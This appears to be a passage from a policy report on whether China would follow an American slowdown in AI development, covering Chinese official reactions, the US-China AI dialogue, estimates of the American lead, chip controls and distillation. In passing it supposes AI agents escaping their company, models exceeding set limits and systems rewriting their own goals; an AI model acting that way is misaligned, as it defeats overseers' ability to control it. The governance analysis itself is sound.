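No Chinese company is known to have postponed a training run in response to Anthropic's delay. But there was very little American restraint to respond to. One company had delayed one run, and President Trump opposed slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Chinese officials and researchers have been reacting mainly to a proposal, so their reactions are only a rough guide to what China would do if the whole American industry slowed.

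### What Chinese officials and advisers have said

Two Chinese ministries replied to Amodei's September essay within two days. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes the state-run newspaper *Global Times* as reporting that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in ...". Stan notes that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal post as though it were White House policy.

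*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper the global governance of AI. Guo did not comment directly on the idea of slowing down, according to Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*. Neither ministry ruled out a Chinese slowdown or named conditions for one in these remarks.

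The *Global Times* was harsher. It published a commentary describing the essay as a Cold War script and interviewed several researchers who agreed. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said no company would slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Such articles show which arguments the government is content to see published, but they are not statements of government policy.

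Three senior academics discussed the question at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published their latest essays. According to The Free Press Journal, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, instead of powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

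The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, was more worried about AI systems that help build their successors. He said this had already begun, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, and warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it.

These men advise the government or study its policies, but they did not announce any new policy. They also disagreed with Amodei less than the headlines suggested. Gao would restrict systems that could go beyond their design or rewrite their own goals, which is close to the self-improvement that Amodei wants to prevent. Gong called for a law requiring companies to report accidents. China has been working on a comprehensive AI law, so it may eventually restrain its companies for its own reasons. If it does so after an American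 slowdown, the timing alone will not show that the American example influenced it.

### Has the AI dialogue begun?

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had established the dialogue. He also proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said limits on chip exports were not part of these talks, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

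After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, the White House said they had agreed to set up the incident channel and to hold another high-level exchange by November, as *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports. China confirmed the plan for a November exchange, which its foreign ministry called a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and the White House called a "Super Intelligence" dialogue.

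EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, by 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or how a government should respond to a warning. The Free Press Journal reported in December that Bessent and his counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and that the status of both arrangements was unclear. There was no public sign that either arrangement had operated.

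The dialogue is poor evidence that Amodei's proposal influenced Beijing, because the governments were already discussing it four months before he published his essay. A working channel could help explain a pause but would not verify one, since neither side would gain the right to check on a training run. If an American company paused because its agents had escaped, a prompt official account of the incident might persuade Chinese officials that their own companies faced the same danger.

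### How much slowing would the lead pay for?

Amodei believes that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and he expects Chinese projects to continue if American ones slow down. He concludes that democracies can slow down by no more than the length of their lead. To allow a longer slowdown, he wants to extend the lead by denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and by stopping *distillation*, in which a company trains its model on the output of someone else's. In his November essay, he still wanted to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls".

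Amodei's first premise depends on what counts as a lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in the best model would become military domination, and why it should outweigh manufacturing, energy or alliances. If that advantage would not bring military domination, the United States could slow down by more than its lead and lose less than Amodei fears.

Estimates of the American lead vary with the test. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average of about seven months from the research organisation Epoch AI, and suggests adding two months because American companies keep their best models private for longer. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best Chinese models with downloadable weights were four to seven months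 behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that the Norwegian researcher Havard Tveit Ihle found a gap of four to six months on tests with published questions and eight to ten on private ones. He thinks Chinese labs may be training their models for the published tests, perhaps without meaning to.

Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about 35 per cent of a four-month lead, 23 per cent of a six-month lead or 12 per cent of a twelve-month lead. On Amodei's reasoning, the United States could keep its lead after one delay of this size, but not after many.

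In his September essay, Amodei wrote that even an extra "year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. By his own rule, a country with a seven-month lead cannot slow down that much alone. It would first have to lengthen its lead or reach an agreement with China. His demand for export controls therefore follows from the shortness of the lead as well as from his distrust of Beijing.

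A six-month lead means that Chinese models now do as well as American models did six months ago. It is misleading to treat this as the time American companies could pause before China caught up, because that also depends on how fast Chinese models improve during the pause. Suppose American models gained 12 points on some test over those six months. If American companies stopped today and Chinese models improved by 1 point a month, China would need a year to draw level. If Chinese companies could improve by 3 points a month by copying, they would need only four months.

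Lifland and his colleagues estimate that delaying a training run by six weeks sets back a company's abilities by only two or three days. The American lead also depends on the country's best models, whichever company makes them, so if OpenAI's models are as good as Anthropic's, a delay at Anthropic does not shrink that lead. A government that does not know whether its lead is four months or ten cannot safely plan to give up more than four.

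### Pause first and negotiate?

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States needs China's agreement. They propose that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

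Even someone who accepts the estimate could doubt the later claim that a pause would make China more willing to agree. Gorbachev stopped testing nuclear weapons for more than eighteen months without persuading Reagan to join him, although the halt did influence Congress.

It is also doubtful that the United States could wait for an answer. Suppose it leads by seven months and wants to keep at least three. If Chinese companies made the same progress as fast as American ones had, the negotiators would have four months. The START treaty took about nine years to negotiate. A Chinese government that wanted to overtake the United States could prolong the talks until the lead was gone, and even one that wanted a deal might not work out inspections in time. A preliminary agreement to pause development during the talks would reduce this problem, but China would have to accept it early.

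If the United States announces beforehand that it will try to slow China down should the talks fail, Beijing has a reason to negotiate. But Beijing may also conclude that Washington paused only to make its later measures look justified, which would weaken the pause as a signal of good faith.

Opponents of any slowdown accept Amodei's two premises but think each lost month matters much more. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. On his figures, a month's delay would use up 11 to 17 per cent of the lead. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. This argument is much stronger against a year-long halt than a six-week one, and it depends on China continuing at the same speed.

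Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at GovAI, doubts that any lead would make American officials comfortable with slowing down. People in Washington told her that stricter chip controls would put the United States far enough ahead to slow down. When she asked how far that was, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks they judge the gap by their fears of China as much as by tests of models, so a wider gap on the tests would not by itself reassure them.

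Qian argues that many of these fears rest on facts that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, although people point to well-known Chinese researchers who have gone home.

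Her conversations are a small sample, but they expose a gap in Amodei's plan, since a government that never decides how large a lead it needs can keep widening it forever. But governments do sometimes feel safe enough to hold back. The United States made its largest nuclear cuts without a treaty in 1991, when the Soviet Union was falling apart. That advantage was far greater than a lead of a few months, so the example is only slightly reassuring.

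### When restraint comes with tighter chip controls

Amodei asks the United States both to slow down and to hold China back. According to Stan, the Chinese technology analyst Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. The *Global Times* described the plan as stifling Chinese development first and then opening conditional talks about slowing down.

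The American government tightened the controls in November with a rule that limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips they had been renting in other countries' data centres. Beijing called the rule "economic coercion", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. The rule followed a scandal over suspected Chinese spying around the chip maker Nvidia and had nothing to do with pacing. But Amodei's second essay appeared less than two weeks later and again endorsed export controls, so a suspicious official in Beijing could easily have seen the two as a single policy.

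Tighter chip controls could undo the effect of a pause. In the earlier example of a costly signal, a pause raised a government's trust in its rival to 0.75, above the 2/3 it needed before holding back. Suppose an American pause has done the same for Beijing, and Washington then tightens the controls. Suppose also that Beijing thinks an untrustworthy United States would certainly tighten them, and a trustworthy one would do so half the time. Beijing's trust then falls to 0.375/(0.375 + 0.25), or 0.6, which is below 2/3, so it keeps racing.

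Relaxing the chip controls would be more convincing, because a United States that wanted supremacy would be very reluctant to do it. But it would also shorten the lead that, in Amodei's view, makes slowing down possible. Anthropic argued in May that the main task for democracies was to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anyone who believes this cannot offer chips as a sign of good faith and will have to find another concession that Beijing values.

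Some evidence also suggests that chip controls are not the main obstacle. Gao and Gong gave reasons for opposing a slowdown that would apply even if China could buy every chip it wanted. China agreed to the AI dialogue even though Washington had kept export controls out of it. During the Cold War, the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades and still signed arms treaties with it. Ma treated American talk of slowing down as itself a form of pressure, so the critics might have rejected Amodei's plan even without the controls. Angry public statements are easy to make and may not reveal what Chinese officials would accept in private.

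Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled an AI race between a leader and a follower, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The outcome depends on the gap between the two, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, which the researchers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, this ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, but reducing the follower's supply of chips does not end it.

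That result suggests putting more effort into sharing evidence of danger. It also suggests that leaders do harm by saying, as Trump has, that the winner will take everything, because a larger prize leaves less room for agreement. However, these conclusions depend on the model's assumptions. A follower with too few chips may be unable to sprint even if it wants to.

### Followers who slow down without choosing to

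Chinese companies might slow down after American ones even if nobody in China wanted to, because they learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk calls this *drafting*, after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. It includes distillation, copying methods that American labs have already proved, and buying training data months later at a lower price. If Chinese progress slowed for lack of American models to learn from, American restraint would have changed China's conduct without trust or inspection. But the Chinese companies would speed up as soon as they could, so this would not be reciprocation.

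The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The observed gap is about half that. The institute estimates that distillation has helped the Chinese labs close the gap by roughly 6.5 months, though ChinaTalk cautions that there is little evidence for this figure.

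The same estimate suggests that the United States could give up a good deal of computing power without losing its lead. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so if every doubling gains the same amount of time, each is worth 3.25 months. American labs that gave up half their computing power would lose 3.25 months of their 13-month lead. If they gave up three-quarters, they would keep 6.5 months. Distillation would erase that remaining lead if it still recovered a fixed 6.5 months for China, but would leave 3.25 months if it recovered half of whatever the gap was. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

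Other evidence suggests that Chinese labs depend on American models. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. American agencies made similar accusations that month, which China called groundless. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, has shown how well training one model on another's output can work. When it trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

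Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese news outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude would help ByteDance catch up but make it hard to overtake. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. Whatever his reason, the ban shows that a Chinese company can decide to stop relying on American models, and others might do the same if those models stopped improving.

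Chinese labs also make their own discoveries. DeepSeek has developed widely admired ways of running models with less computing power. More than half of the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, although many work in the United States. ChinaTalk argues, however, that labs with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, and that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones.

A more serious difficulty is that Chinese companies could keep using existing American models during a pause in American training. A company seven months behind would still have seven months of American progress to learn from, so it could keep catching up quickly and would lose the benefit of drafting only as it drew level. Drafting is therefore a better reason to expect China to struggle to overtake a paused United States than to expect it to slow down immediately.

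Holding back finished models would work faster. If American companies kept training but released each model six months later, Chinese companies would wait six months longer to learn from it, and the real gap might widen. ChinaTalk considers such a delay much safer for the American lead than a limit on computing power. But the delay would not slow the growth of AI's abilities, so it would not reduce the danger that a company loses control of a model before releasing it.

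Events in late 2026 offer a partial test of how much Chinese companies depend on American chips and models. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule on rented chips would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips, and the gap could grow to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The reported cause of Zhipu's delays was this shortage, not Anthropic's restraint, although the dates alone could suggest a response to it. American companies were also making distillation harder that autumn, so the delays cannot show how much each measure contributed.

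Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards last, Chinese companies will probably fall further behind, but how fast they advance will also depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would have less effect on them. Chip controls may have a similar effect over a longer period. Lau expects every Chinese company to rely on domestic chips eventually, and DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei chips.
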